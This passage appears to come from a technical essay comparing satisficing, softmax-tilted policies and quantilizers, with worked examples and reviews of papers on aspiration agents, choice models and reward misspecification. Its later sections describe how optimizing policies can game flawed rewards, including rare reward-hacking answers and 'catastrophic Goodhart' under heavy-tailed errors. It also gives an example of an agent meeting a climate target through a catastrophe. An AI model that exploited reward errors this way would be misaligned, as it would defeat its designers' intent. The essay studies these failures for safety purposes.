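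The test assumes that the rewards have a meaningful zero. A reward model fit only to comparisons between answers doesn't have one, because adding a constant to every reward leaves the comparisons unchanged. An aspiration of 1.6 would then be arbitrary. A designer could instead ask for an average reward 0.8 above the reference policy's, and added constants would no longer affect the agent's behavior, just as they don't affect a fixed-β agent's. Doubling the rewards would still distinguish the two agents, lowering the probability of D to 12 percent with the relative aspiration but raising it to 55 percent with a fixed β.

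A developer can also supply the aspiration from outside the policy, by trying larger and larger values of β and stopping when the average reward seems acceptable. The developer has then satisficed, but the policy with that final β contains no such standard and will still favour higher rewards if the rewards later change.

### Agents that do have aspirations

Some researchers build the standard into the agent. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, a user gives an agent several metrics and a set of acceptable values for their expected totals. The agent is not supposed to maximize any of the metrics. For example, an instruction to buy ten apples or oranges for at most €1 each becomes a set of acceptable combinations of apples, oranges and money spent.

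The agent knows how its actions are likely to change the world, and plans roughly as follows:

1. Before acting, it works out which expected totals it can still achieve from each state and after each action. To keep this manageable, it approximates the possibilities using the totals of a few fixed plans.
2. In each state, it selects one candidate action freely and others that can correct the average in different directions.
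3. It gives each candidate an aspiration of its own, by shifting the current one and shrinking it until it fits what that action can achieve.
4. It randomizes among the candidates so that the average of their aspirations stays within the current one, with as much probability as possible on the freely chosen action.
5. It acts, observes the new state and carries a suitably adjusted aspiration forward.

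If the agent's model of the world is right and the chosen plans can reach the aspiration, the expected totals fall within the acceptable set. Computing time grows only linearly with the number of possible transitions between states.

However, an agent can meet an average in terrible ways. The SatisfIA project gives the example of restoring the pre-industrial climate. An agent could hit the target temperature in expectation by randomly causing either an ice age or a runaway greenhouse effect.

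The aspiration doesn't determine how the agent reaches the average, so the paper adds safety criteria meant to make the agent more conservative. Staying close to a trusted reference could be one such criterion. If an agent aims for an average of at least 1.6 and breaks ties by minimizing KL divergence from the reference, it follows the tilted policy with β = 0.513. A satisficing design can therefore use a tilted policy, provided the agent recalculates β from its aspiration whenever the rewards change.

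Jobst Heitzig, a co-author of that paper, has also worked on policies without such a target. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes an AI agent that tries to increase people's ability to reach a wide range of goals. A finite exponent, chosen to avoid the risks of over-optimization, limits how strongly the agent favours actions with better long-term consequences for that ability. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) uses a related formula, which reduces to softmax over a measure of long-term human power when the agent knows which state each action leads to. Heitzig and Potham describe this agent as "softly maximizing" the measure. The description fits because an action that leads to more power is always more likely to be chosen, with no level of power treated as enough.

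### Softsatisficing

Tatsuji Takahashi's group at Tokyo Denki University has built the aspiration level into the softmax formula. They started from the rule that Tamatsukuri and Takahashi analysed, which scores each gamble by multiplying its number of trials by its surplus over the aspiration level. While every gamble falls short of that level, trying one makes its score more negative, so the agent moves on to another and the scores gradually even out.

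Kamiya (2022), in *Softsatisficing*, a doctoral thesis in Japanese, works out how often the agent tries each option once the scores are equal. The share of trials is inversely proportional to the option's shortfall:

π(x) ∝ 1/(L − r(x))

Here L is the aspiration level, and r(x) is the agent's current estimate of the option's value. Since 1/(L − r(x)) equals exp(−log(L − r(x))), Kamiya can write this as a softmax in which each option has its own inverse temperature, which depends on L. The formula applies only while every estimate is below L. When an option's estimate reaches L, the agent takes that option with probability 1.

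Applied to the four answers, the rule behaves very differently from an ordinary softmax:

| Aspiration level | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 2) | D (reward 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4.1 | 0.022 | 0.029 | 0.043 | 0.906 |
| 5 | 0.112 | 0.140 | 0.187 | 0.561 |
| 10 | 0.199 | 0.221 | 0.249 | 0.331 |

Raising β makes an ordinary softmax concentrate on the best option, but a softsatisficing agent chooses more randomly as its aspiration level rises above the best option's value, because the differences between options hardly matter when all of them are far from good enough. Kamiya compares this to an athlete who will make small adjustments to their existing technique when trying to beat a personal best, but may need to try something else entirely when far from the world record.

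Softsatisficing also passes the changed-rewards test. With a level of 5, adding 1 to every reward raises D's reward to the level and its probability from 0.561 to 1.

Kamiya simulated the rule on nine gambles with winning probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9, using several aspiration levels and averaging over 1,000 runs. Its losses relative to always choosing the best gamble were about the same as the original rule's, apart from small differences early on. This supports the thesis's claim that the rule approximates the original. Kamiya leaves it to later experiments to test whether people or animals choose this way.

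*Reinforcement Learning with a Focus on Adjusting Policies to Reach Targets* (2024) presents a later version for neural networks. The agent computes its scores one way when some action exceeds the aspiration level and another way when none does, then passes the scores through a softmax. Knowing that an agent uses a softmax therefore isn't enough to tell whether it has a standard, and one also has to look at how the scores are computed.

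Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, show how the aspiration enters the original rule. Its choices are the same as those of an agent that estimates each option's value as

(1 − ρ)·L + ρ·(average payoff so far)

where ρ is the option's share of all trials. The aspiration level acts like a prior belief about every option. Suppose L is 0.8 and an option has paid 0.5 on average. If it accounts for half of all trials, its estimate is 0.65. If the agent then neglects it until its share falls to a tenth, the estimate drifts back up to 0.77, although the agent has forgotten nothing. The option starts to look worth another try.

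Shinriki and colleagues find that when the satisfactory level is out of reach, the agent never stops exploring, and that letting it adjust the level in light of the evidence reduces its losses. Simon's house seller makes a similar adjustment by lowering the price. A tilted policy does not have this problem because it has no target level.

### Does solving an optimization problem make an agent a maximizer?

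A sceptic could reply that all these agents maximize something, since the agent with an average requirement and the threshold satisficer both minimize KL divergence. But as Ortega and colleagues remark, one can construct an objective for any policy, so by this standard every agent would be a maximizer.

The SatisfIA project avoids this by defining a maximizer by its procedure. A maximizer starts with an objective function, uses an optimization algorithm to find, at least approximately, the action with the highest expected value, and takes that action. An objective constructed afterwards to fit the agent's behaviour doesn't count. On this definition, a tilted policy with a small β is not a maximizer, because the agent draws an action at random instead of taking the best one. With a large β, the agent takes a nearly optimal action almost every time, so whether it is a maximizer depends on how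 loosely "approximately" is interpreted.

SatisfIA distinguishes functions of the world, which an agent must not maximize, from functions of the agent's own policy, which it may optimize. This distinction gives opposite verdicts on the same policy, because that policy solves both of the dual problems. It gets the most reward possible from a change of 0.228 nats, which maximizes a function of the world, and it also makes the smallest change that gives an average reward of 1.6, which minimizes a function of the policy.

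The two agents act differently as soon as the rewards change, so this is less paradoxical than it sounds. The distinction depends on what an agent would do in other circumstances, which a table of its current probabilities can't show.

SatisfIA's hypothesis, read literally, permits J at any β, because J includes a KL term that depends on the policy, however small that term is. But at β = 1000, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies an option's odds by about 22,000, so the policy is a maximizer for most practical purposes.

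A stricter rule could forbid any objective that keeps increasing with expected reward. It would exclude J and the budgeted maximizer. It would permit the agent that aims for an average of 1.6, but also one that aims for an average of 4 and so always answers D. An aspiration makes an agent moderate only if it is below the highest average the agent could achieve, and someone has to decide how far below.

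## Whether the randomness is error or part of the choice

Calling a tilted policy "a maximizer with noise" suggests that it aims for the best option and sometimes misses. One well-known model works this way and produces exactly the softmax formula. Other models produce the same formula with an agent that makes no mistakes. In these, randomizing makes good use of limited information, guards against an opponent, or reflects the value the agent places on being able to choose.

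### A maximizer that misjudges rewards

Caplin and colleagues compared the stopping rule with a random utility model, in which an agent sees each option's reward plus a random error and picks the option with the highest sum. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution with scale 1/β, the agent's choices follow softmax. The Gumbel distribution is a bell curve with a longer tail on the high side, and an error drawn from it is below t with probability exp(−exp(−β·t)).

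To see why this gives softmax, take answers C and D, with rewards 2 and 4. Let v(x) be the reward of x plus its error, and define T(x) = exp(−β·v(x)), which is small when x looks good. Substituting into the Gumbel formula gives

P(T(x) > s) = exp(−s·exp(β·r(x)))

This is the distribution of the waiting time for an event that happens at a constant rate of exp(β·r(x)). Picking the answer that looks best means picking the one whose event happens first. If the rates for C and D are c and d, the chance that D comes first is

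∫ d·exp(−d·s)·exp(−c·s) ds = d/(c + d)

with the integral running from zero to infinity. At β = 1 the rates are exp(2) and exp(4), so the agent picks D 88.1 percent of the time. Dividing through by d turns the result into 1/(1 + exp(−β·[r(D) − r(C)])), the softmax formula for two options. With more options, each one still wins in proportion to its rate.

Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, credits Holman and Marley with the link between Gumbel errors and Luce's 1959 choice axiom, under which the odds between two options don't depend on which other options are available. Yellott found that other error distributions also satisfy the axiom when people choose between two options. With three or more options and independent errors from a common distribution, only Gumbel errors do, as Pitis notes. A maximizer with normally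 distributed errors therefore doesn't follow softmax exactly.

If the reference policy is uneven, an agent that chooses directly among the options must also misjudge some of them systematically. Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2017), in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, rewrite unequal starting weights as a shift in each option's payoff. For the four answers at β = 1, the shift is log π0(x), which lowers A's payoff by 0.69 and D's by 3.00. The agent doesn't need this bias if it instead chooses among 20 tickets, ten marked A, six B, three C and one D, and misjudges each ticket independently. A then has ten chances to look good and D has one, but the agent still picks D 53 percent of the time, as the tilted policy does.

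Errors can have larger effects when several agents respond to one another. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, study players who choose noisily according to expected payoff and expect others to do the same. In equilibrium, each player's probabilities are a noisy response to everyone else's actual probabilities. Suppose Row wins 4 if both players show heads and 1 if both show tails, while Column wins 1 if the coins differ. In the Nash equilibrium, Row shows heads half the time and Column one time in five. If both follow softmax with β = 1, Row shows heads 72 percent of the time and Column 39 percent, because the prize of 4 makes Row favor heads and Column only partly adjusts.

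McKelvey and Palfrey fitted their model to data from several experiments. But *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) proves that such a model can fit any distribution of behaviour in any game of this kind unless the errors are restricted further. A good fit is therefore evidence of error only if the researcher restricted the possible errors beforehand.

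### Mistake or unobserved taste

The random term in these models needn't be a mistake. Kristensen and Zhu (2026) explain in *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* that, in the standard economic reading, choosers know their payoffs fully but researchers can't see part of them. For example, a commuter who usually takes the train may drive today because she has heavy shopping to carry, which looks random only to someone who doesn't know about the shopping.

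The two readings imply the same choice frequencies but different average earnings. With C and D at β = 1, an agent that misjudges rewards earns 3.76 on average. If the random terms are instead real parts of the payoff, with an average of zero, the agent earns 4.13 on average, which is more than the reward of D because the agent takes C only when C is better that day. The difference of 0.37 equals the entropy of the agent's choices divided by β.

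The Gumbel model shows that a softmax policy's choices match those of an agent that always takes the option with the highest total, where the total includes a random term. This doesn't by itself show that the policy makes mistakes, because someone who calls the random term an error still has to say what the agent is wrong about.

### Paying for information

Rational inattention, a theory from economics, starts from an agent that doesn't know the rewards and has to pay to learn about them. The agent decides what to find out, observes a signal and picks the option with the highest expected reward. Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay showed in 2015 that if the cost is proportional to the information gained, measured as mutual information, the best strategy has the form

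P(x | rewards) = p0(x)·exp(r(x)/λ) / Σ p0(y)·exp(r(y)/λ)

Here λ is the utility the agent gives up for each nat of information, so 1/λ corresponds to β. The weight p0(x) is how often the agent chooses x on average across all the situations it might face. According to *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026), an agent may leave some uncertainty unresolved because learning more would not be worth it. If λ is zero, the agent learns which option is better and takes it.

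For example, the agent might choose between two boxes, one containing a reward of 1 and the other nothing, with either arrangement equally likely. At λ = 1, it acquires 0.11 nats of information and picks the right box 73 percent of the time. Its expected reward minus the information penalty is 0.62. Guessing would give 0.50, and learning the answer for certain would give 0.31, because the penalty would be 0.69. The agent picks the wrong box 27 percent of the time, but no other strategy would give it a higher expected reward after the penalty at this λ.

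Unlike a reference policy, the weights p0 come from the agent's own optimization. If the agent believes there is at least a 73.1 percent chance that the left box holds the reward, it acquires no information and always takes that box. Fosgerau and colleagues note that such an agent can exclude some options entirely, whereas a tilted policy excludes only what its reference excludes. Rational inattention therefore justifies the exponential factor in the tilted policy, but it justifies the reference only if the reference equals the agent's best average behaviour.

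Ortega and Lee (2018), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, describe an agent that can't reason about the resources its own planning uses. It tries to maximize expected reward until it runs out of resources, but to an outside observer it looks as if it is deliberately maximizing J, the expected reward minus the KL penalty. On this reading, the phrase "a maximizer with a brake" fits well, because the agent would have increased expected reward further if it could. The rationally inattentive agent, by contrast, stops learning because more information isn't worth the effort.

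### Protection against an adversary

Ortega and Lee's main result is a proof that the tilted policy does best in a game against an imaginary adversary. The agent chooses its policy, and the adversary then subtracts an amount C(x) from each option's reward. The adversary receives a penalty of Σ π0(x)·exp(β·C(x)), which grows as the subtracted amounts grow.

At β = 1, the adversary's best cost for each option is the logarithm of its weight ratio. The adversary takes 2.36 from D and 0.36 from C, and it adds 0.64 to B and 1.64 to A because negative costs reduce its penalty. Every answer is then worth 1.64, so the agent has no reason to switch. If the agent always answered D, the adversary would take 3.00 and leave it with 1.00. J is therefore 1.64 for the first policy and 1.00 for the second.

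Randomness can also protect a search from manipulation. Ortega and colleagues point out that if an agent inspects options in a fixed order, someone can exploit this by putting the good ones last.

In reinforcement learning, *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) showed that rewarding entropy is equivalent to optimizing for the worst case among certain reward functions. In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) extended the result to changes in how the environment works. They trained agents to push a puck to a goal and then added an obstacle. An agent trained on reward alone always used the same route and almost always hit the obstacle, while one trained with an entropy bonus used many routes and often got around it.

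For a single choice with a reference policy, J(π) is the lowest average of the true reward r′ that π could receive, given that

Σ π0(x)·exp(β·[r(x) − r′(x)]) ≤ 1

This condition greatly limits the protection. No single term in the sum can exceed 1, so at β = 1 the stated reward of D can be too high by at most log 20, or 3.00. Any overstatement must also come with an understatement elsewhere. The guarantee doesn't cover the case where D's true reward is −100. Eysenbach and Levine likewise stress that a policy is robust to changes in the environment only if it is trained on a more pessimistic reward than the one the designer cares about, and with a fairly large entropy coefficient, which corresponds to a small β.

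An agent that randomizes to protect itself in case the stated rewards are wrong is maximizing its worst-case reward. It randomizes deliberately, not by mistake, and it doesn't settle for a reward that is merely good enough. If it knew the stated rewards were correct, it would have no reason to randomize.

### Pitis's argument from axioms

Pitis looks for a justification of softmax that doesn't depend on noise, costs or opponents. The obstacle is Independence, a standard axiom of expected utility theory. It implies that a lottery is worth the weighted average of its outcomes, but the entropy bonus makes a softmax choice worth more than that.

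Pitis resolves the conflict by separating chance from choice. Independence applies to chance, where the environment determines the outcome. When the agent chooses the outcome, it could have chosen another, so the situation may be worth more than a lottery with the same probabilities. Pitis calls this extra value the option premium.

Two pairs of axioms govern choice. The first pair concerns independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Policy IIA is the familiar condition that the odds between two options depend only on the gap between their rewards. Under value IIA, an option's probability depends only on how much value the menu would lose without it. The second pair concerns monotonicity. A better option must receive a strictly higher probability, and improving an option must never make the menu less valuable.

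Once there are three options, Policy IIA makes the odds of choosing one option over another an exponential function of the gap in their values. The odds of C over A must equal the odds of C over B times the odds of B over A. So if a gap of 1 gives odds of k, a gap of 2 must give odds of k², and only exponential functions satisfy this rule for all gaps while being strictly monotonic. Value IIA then implies that the option premium equals the policy's entropy divided by β.

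For the four answers with a uniform reference and β = 1, the mean reward is 3.59 and the premium is 0.60, so the menu is worth 4.19. Removing D lowers the menu's value by 1.78, and D's probability is 1 − exp(−1.78), or 83 percent. Removing A, the worst answer, would raise the mean reward to 3.65 but lower the menu's value by 0.015, so the agent places a small value on being free to choose it.

A threshold satisficer with an aspiration level of 1 and a uniform reference breaks all four axioms if we value its menu by mean reward:

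| Axiom | What the threshold satisficer does |
|---|---|
| Policy IIA | B beats A by 1 and C beats B by 1, but the satisficer never picks A and picks B and C equally often |
| Policy monotonicity | It gives B, C and D one third each, despite their different rewards |
| Value IIA | C and D are equally likely, but removing C raises the mean by 0.17 and removing D lowers it by 0.83 |
| Value monotonicity | Improving A from 0 to 1 makes it acceptable and lowers the mean from 2.33 to 2.00 |

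If we instead count every acceptable answer as equally valuable, the satisficer satisfies value monotonicity but still violates the other three axioms. But it obeys Luce's original axiom among acceptable answers, because B and C remain equally likely whatever other answers are available.

Strict monotonicity rules out a plateau by assumption, so the theorem doesn't show that satisficing is a mistake. Anyone who thinks that some rewards are good enough will reject that axiom. The axiom also excludes a pure maximizer, which gives A, B and C zero probability although their rewards differ.

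Pitis acknowledges other limits. The theorem doesn't determine β, and it assumes that choice is valuable. It also depends heavily on Value IIA, which is a strong assumption. The theorem covers softmax with a uniform reference. For a KL-regularized policy, Pitis suggests a version of IIA that adds the reference odds.

IIA also gives odd results when some options are nearly the same. In Pitis's example, a language model chooses among eleven equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. Softmax gives the ten paraphrases about 91 percent of the probability and the distinct response about 9 percent. Grouping the paraphrases and choosing between groups first can correct this. A threshold satisficer that draws uniformly from the eleven responses has the same problem, because it also counts each paraphrase as a separate option.

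### Telling the accounts apart

A single set of choice frequencies can't identify the source of the randomness. Fosgerau and colleagues prove that for every random utility model with additive errors, some model of costly information gives the same choice probabilities. *Identification in discrete choice models with imperfect information* (2019) cites another equivalence, between some models in which evidence builds up over time and models in which the agent picks its information all at once.

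Observing choices in different situations helps researchers tell whether randomness is error or part of the choice. *A note on equivalent Thurstone models* proves that, for any number of options, two random utility models with different kinds of error can make the same predictions for every choice among that many options but different predictions once there is one more. Kristensen and Zhu show that researchers can identify the systematic parts of rewards and information costs if observed conditions vary enough, even without knowing the agent's prior beliefs. Those beliefs are harder to recover if people also differ in ways that researchers can't observe.

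The table compares three simple accounts of a choice between a reward of 1 and a reward of 0. Each entry is the probability of picking the better option, starting from β = 1 or λ = 1.

| Change | Independent errors | Costly information | Softmax by design |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Double both rewards | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Allow unlimited free inspection | 100% | 100% | 73% |
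| Add nine copies of the worse option | 21% | 73% | 21% |
| Tell the agent that today's worse option is usually better (80% of the time) | 73% | 0% | 73% |

Extra time separates these accounts if the agent can use it to look again, but raising the stakes doesn't. An agent that averages 25 independent looks at each option picks the better one 99.7 percent of the time, whereas another look doesn't improve the choices of a softmax policy when the rewards are already known.

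Copies matter because an agent that must spend effort to get information treats options it knows to be identical as one. The other two accounts' predictions depend on further assumptions. The better option keeps its 73 percent chance of being chosen if the agent misjudges all the copies in the same way, or if the reference policy divides one option's probability among its copies.

Offering an agent the same choice repeatedly can reveal a stable hidden taste, since an agent with fixed tastes will pick the same option every time. Varied choices could come from either new errors each time or deliberate randomization. To distinguish these, an experimenter could tell the agent which option it just picked and what each one is worth, then let it switch. An agent that had misjudged the rewards would want to switch from C to D, while one that randomized on purpose might not.

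With a computer program, we can also look at the code, but even that may need interpretation. A programmer can sample from a softmax by adding Gumbel noise to each score and picking the option with the highest total. The program then performs noisy maximization, although it has the correct rewards and the programmer added the noise deliberately. Whether its choice of C is an error depends on the standard, since choosing C over D loses 2 in reward, but always choosing D is worse than randomizing when measured by J.

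### An experiment with people

*Foraging models explain human exploration in uncertain tasks* (Zid, Laurie and colleagues, 2026) compared softmax with a threshold rule in five experiments. In the first, 258 people chose 300 times between two decks of cards. An ace paid $0.02, a two paid nothing, and the share of aces in each deck drifted unpredictably. Participants could learn about a deck only by drawing from it.

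In the softmax model, a person estimates the value of both decks and compares them. In the threshold model, a person tracks only the value of the deck in use and tends to leave when it falls below a fixed level. Zid and colleagues scored both models with the Akaike information criterion, which penalizes extra parameters; lower scores are better. The softmax model scored 49,840 and the threshold model 47,675.

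Participants also switched decks less often when both decks were good. A threshold rule predicts this because it responds to the level of reward, while softmax responds only to the difference between the decks. In a second experiment, with 95 people, the two decks' chances of giving a reward always summed to 1, which removed variation in the decks' overall quality. The threshold model still did better, scoring 14,117 against 14,746 (lower is better). It also did better on the group data in the other three experiments, which had 270, 150 and 29 participants.

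When Zid and colleagues tuned simulated agents for the first task, those using softmax chose the better deck more often than those using a threshold, by 18 percentage points on average, so higher profits don't explain why the threshold rule fit people's choices better. One elaborate softmax model, which added a tendency to repeat earlier choices, fit people better than the basic threshold model, but a threshold model with a similar tendency fit better still. Zid and colleagues caution that people might compare options more if the stakes were higher.

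The winning rule is itself noisy. The probability of staying with a deck of estimated value v, when the threshold is ρ, is

1/(1 + exp(−β·[v − ρ]))

With β = 10 and a threshold of 0.5, a person stays 88 percent of the time at a value of 0.7 and 98 percent at 0.9. This is the softmax formula for two options, with a standard in place of the second deck. As with softsatisficing, an agent whose choices follow a softmax may still have a standard.

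A threshold can also affect choices through the estimated values of the options. *Stochastic satisficing account of confidence in uncertain value-based decisions* tests models in which the estimated value of an unchosen option drifts toward an acceptability threshold. Someone with a high threshold soon expects more from the unchosen option and so switches often.

### Error and satisficing are separate questions

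Whether the randomness is an error and whether the rule satisfices are independent of each other, and all four combinations exist:

| | Satisfices | Doesn't satisfice |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness is error | An agent that applies a threshold but misjudges values | An agent that takes the best option but misjudges rewards |
| Randomness is part of the choice | A threshold satisficer that draws options at random | A tilted policy that maximizes J |

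Showing that a tilted policy doesn't make mistakes moves it from the top row to the bottom row, but doesn't settle which column it belongs in. An agent can randomize for good reasons, such as because information is hard to get or there may be an opponent, and still give weight to every increase in reward. A person who sometimes abandons an acceptable deck by mistake may still be satisficing.

An agent that tries to maximize reward but misjudges the four rewards would answer D every time if it judged them correctly. With correct judgement, an agent with a threshold of 1 would stop accepting A but still accept B, C or D. The first agent is moderate only because of its errors, so anything that improves its judgement, such as more computing power, brings its behaviour closer to maximizing. A tilted policy that already knows the rewards has no errors to correct, so its moderation lasts until someone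 changes β, the reference or the rewards.

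## Rules that level off, and what happens when the reward is wrong

In the examples so far, an answer with a reward of 4 really was better than one with a reward of 2. Real rewards are less reliable, because a reward model can overrate an answer and a designer can leave out something people care about. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent whose task is to win money on the stock market, without regard for whether it causes a crash. If "satisficer" and "softened maximizer" are useful labels, they should help us predict which rules do the most damage in such cases.

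### Quantilizers

The announcement introduced Jessica Taylor's paper on the quantilizer, a rule designed to limit this kind of damage. A quantilizer ranks the options by reward and takes them from the top down until they make up a fraction q of the reference policy's probability. It then chooses among these options in proportion to their reference probabilities. If the last option would take the total past q, only the part of its probability needed to reach q counts. With q = 1 the quantilizer is the reference policy, and with a small enough q it always picks the best option.

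With q = 0.5, the quantilizer keeps three of the four answers, D, C and B, whose reference probabilities of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.30 sum to 0.5. Dividing each by 0.5 gives 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the same policy as the threshold satisficer with an aspiration level of 1. With q = 0.2, the quantilizer matches the satisficer with an aspiration level of 2.

The two rules respond differently when the rewards change, because the satisficer fixes a level of reward while the quantilizer fixes a share of the reference. A quantilizer depends only on the order of the rewards, so adding a constant to every reward or changing their scale has no effect on it.

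Taylor's guarantee concerns harm that the reward doesn't record. Let c(x) be the harm that option x does, with c(x) never negative. A quantilizer Q gives no option more than π0(x)/q, so its average harm satisfies

Σ Q(x)·c(x) ≤ Σ [π0(x)/q]·c(x) = (1/q)·(average harm under the reference)

This proof doesn't use the reward, so a designer can rely on the bound without knowing what the harm is, as long as the reference policy's average harm is tolerable. The bound requires that harm never be negative. Otherwise, making an unusually beneficial option less likely would also do damage, which the bound doesn't cover.

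Suppose D does 100 units of harm and the other answers do none. The reference policy's average harm is 5, and the quantilizer with q = 0.5 doubles it to 10, the most the bound allows. The tilted policy at β = 1 gives answer D 53 percent of the time, so its average harm is 53.

The same proof works for any rule with a ceiling on its weight ratios. Best-of-n has no plateau, but it has a ceiling of n, so best-of-4 at most quadruples the reference's average harm. A plateau guarantees a ceiling. If every option at or above some reward has the same weight ratio, and the reference produces such options with probability S, that ratio can't exceed 1/S, because the options' probabilities would otherwise sum to more than 1.

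### A rare answer that fools the reward

The tilted policy's weight ratios also have a ceiling, but for a rare option the ceiling is too high to help. Suppose the reference gives a fifth answer one time in a million, and this answer does a million units of harm. The reference's average harm is then 1, so each rule's average harm equals its weight ratio for this answer.

| Reward of the harmful answer | Tilted policy, β = 1 | Quantilizer, q = 0.5 |
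|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.6 | 2 |
| 8 | 578 | 2 |
| 12 | 30,613 | 2 |
| 16 | 632,920 | 2 |

A limit on KL divergence doesn't prevent such high ratios. The tilted policy for the original four answers is 1.07 nats from its reference. At the same divergence, another policy could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million answer to about 10 percent, a weight ratio of roughly 100,000. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the weight ratio over the policy's choices, so an enormous ratio adds little to the divergence if the policy chooses that answer only occasionally.

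Both rules maximize reward under a limit on how far they may depart from the reference. The tilted policy limits KL divergence, and the quantilizer limits the largest weight ratio. The quantilizer fills its quota from the top of the ranking, so no other policy with the same limit can earn more. In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, Gillen (2023) makes the related point that quantilizers are optimal for someone who knows only the average harm under the reference and wants to cap it under the new policy. Solving a constrained maximization problem therefore doesn't make a rule dangerous, and the choice of constraint matters more.

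### Choosing q from the size of the error

One way to choose q is to follow Gillen's proposal and set the strength of optimization according to how reliable the reward is. Suppose we know only that the reward overstates the true value by at most 0.2 on average under the reference. In the worst case, the whole error falls on the option with the highest weight ratio. For the rules below, that option can be D, which has probability 0.05 under the reference and a stated reward of 4. Since 0.05 × 4 = 0.2, all of D's stated reward could be false.

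| Rule | Mean reward | Largest weight ratio | Lowest possible mean true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.80 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 1.60 | 2 | 1.20 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.2 | 2.50 | 5 | 1.50 |
| Tilted policy, β = 0.5 | 1.57 | 4.2 | 0.74 |
| Tilted policy, β = 1 | 2.71 | 10.6 | 0.59 |
| Always D | 4.00 | 20 | 0 |

The last column is the mean reward minus 0.2 times the largest weight ratio. The tilted policy at β = 1 can do slightly worse than the reference, while the quantilizer with q = 0.2 is sure to do much better. If the average error were at most 0.05, always answering D would be the best rule in the table, with a guaranteed value of 3, so a more moderate rule is better only when the error is large enough.

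This comparison favours the quantilizer because Taylor showed that a quantilizer is always optimal when we know only a bound on the average error. A commenter on Gillen's post replies that nearly every way of restraining a policy, including a KL penalty, is optimal against some set of errors, so the choice depends on which errors we expect. The earlier worst-case guarantee for the tilted policy at β = 1 covered overstatements of D up to 3.00, so it doesn't cover an error of 4. Gillen finds that when the uncertainty is described in more detail, the best policy sometimes isn't a quantilizer either, and avoids the highest-scoring options if their estimates are too noisy.

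Quantilizers have practical problems too. If an agent quantilizes 20 choices in a row with q = 0.5, the weight ratio of the whole sequence can reach 2²⁰, or about a million, so a series of fairly ordinary actions can add up to a very unusual plan. Gillen suggests choosing each action in light of the earlier ones so that the whole plan stays within the limit. A commenter on a newsletter from Forethought, a research organisation, says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. Gillen proposes ordinary KL-regularized training with a reward that smooths a yes-or-no test of whether an option is in the top fraction.

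### When rewards have heavy tails

The tilted policy can fail more completely if very high rewards are not rare enough. A distribution has a heavy upper tail if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than exp(−t·x) for every positive t. Incomes and financial returns are standard examples. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error, and ask what happens when U has a heavy upper tail under the reference.

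One consequence is that the tilted policy no longer exists. Its normalizing sum Z includes every option with a reward above x, so

Z ≥ exp(β·x)·P(r > x)

For a heavy-tailed reward, the right side grows without limit as x rises, for any β. Suppose the probability that the reward exceeds x is 1/x³ for all x ≥ 1. With β = 1, the right side is about 22 at x = 10, 61,000 at x = 20 and 400 million at x = 30. Z is therefore infinite, and so is the best attainable J, which equals (1/β)·log Z.

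Kwa and colleagues prove that a policy can then achieve an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference. They pick a high threshold t and raise the probability that the reward exceeds it to c/t, for some constant c. The average reward rises by about c or more, because rewards of at least t now occur with probability c/t. The KL divergence is about (c/t)·log(c/[t·P(r > t)]), which shrinks to zero as t rises if the tail is heavy.

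The table applies this construction with c = 10 to the 1/x³ tail, whose mean under the reference is 1.5. The last column shows the divergence for a light tail, where the chance of exceeding x is exp(−x).

| Threshold t | New chance of exceeding t | Mean reward, heavy tail | KL, heavy tail (nats) | KL, light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 16.4 | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 16.5 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
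| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 16.5 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the light tail, the policy needs a KL divergence of about 10 nats wherever it puts the threshold. Kwa and colleagues prove that when rewards are light-tailed, limiting the KL divergence also limits the policy's average reward, which approaches the reference policy's average as the divergence goes to zero.

If V is light-tailed and the error makes the reward heavy-tailed, a policy very close to the reference can therefore get an enormous reward with almost no gain in true value. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. "Catastrophic" here means that optimization achieves nothing, not that it does active harm. They extend the result to language models, where each step adds a token and the reward depends only on the finished text.

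These theorems show that bad policies with high scores exist, but training may not find them. When the KL coefficient is fixed, Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the divergence will both keep growing, which might still raise V. They are more pessimistic about a fixed KL cap, because once the average reward is large, a policy can score higher by making its rare reward hacks more extreme, even if its other answers get worse.

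### Errors that are light-tailed

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then the average of V grows without limit as β rises. This happens because the factor exp(β·[V + X]) splits into exp(β·V)·exp(β·X), so when V and X are independent, the policy tilts V exactly as it would without the error X. This works at every β only if the tails are thinner than any exponential, as a normal distribution's are. An exponential tail also counts as light, but it makes Z infinite once β is too large.

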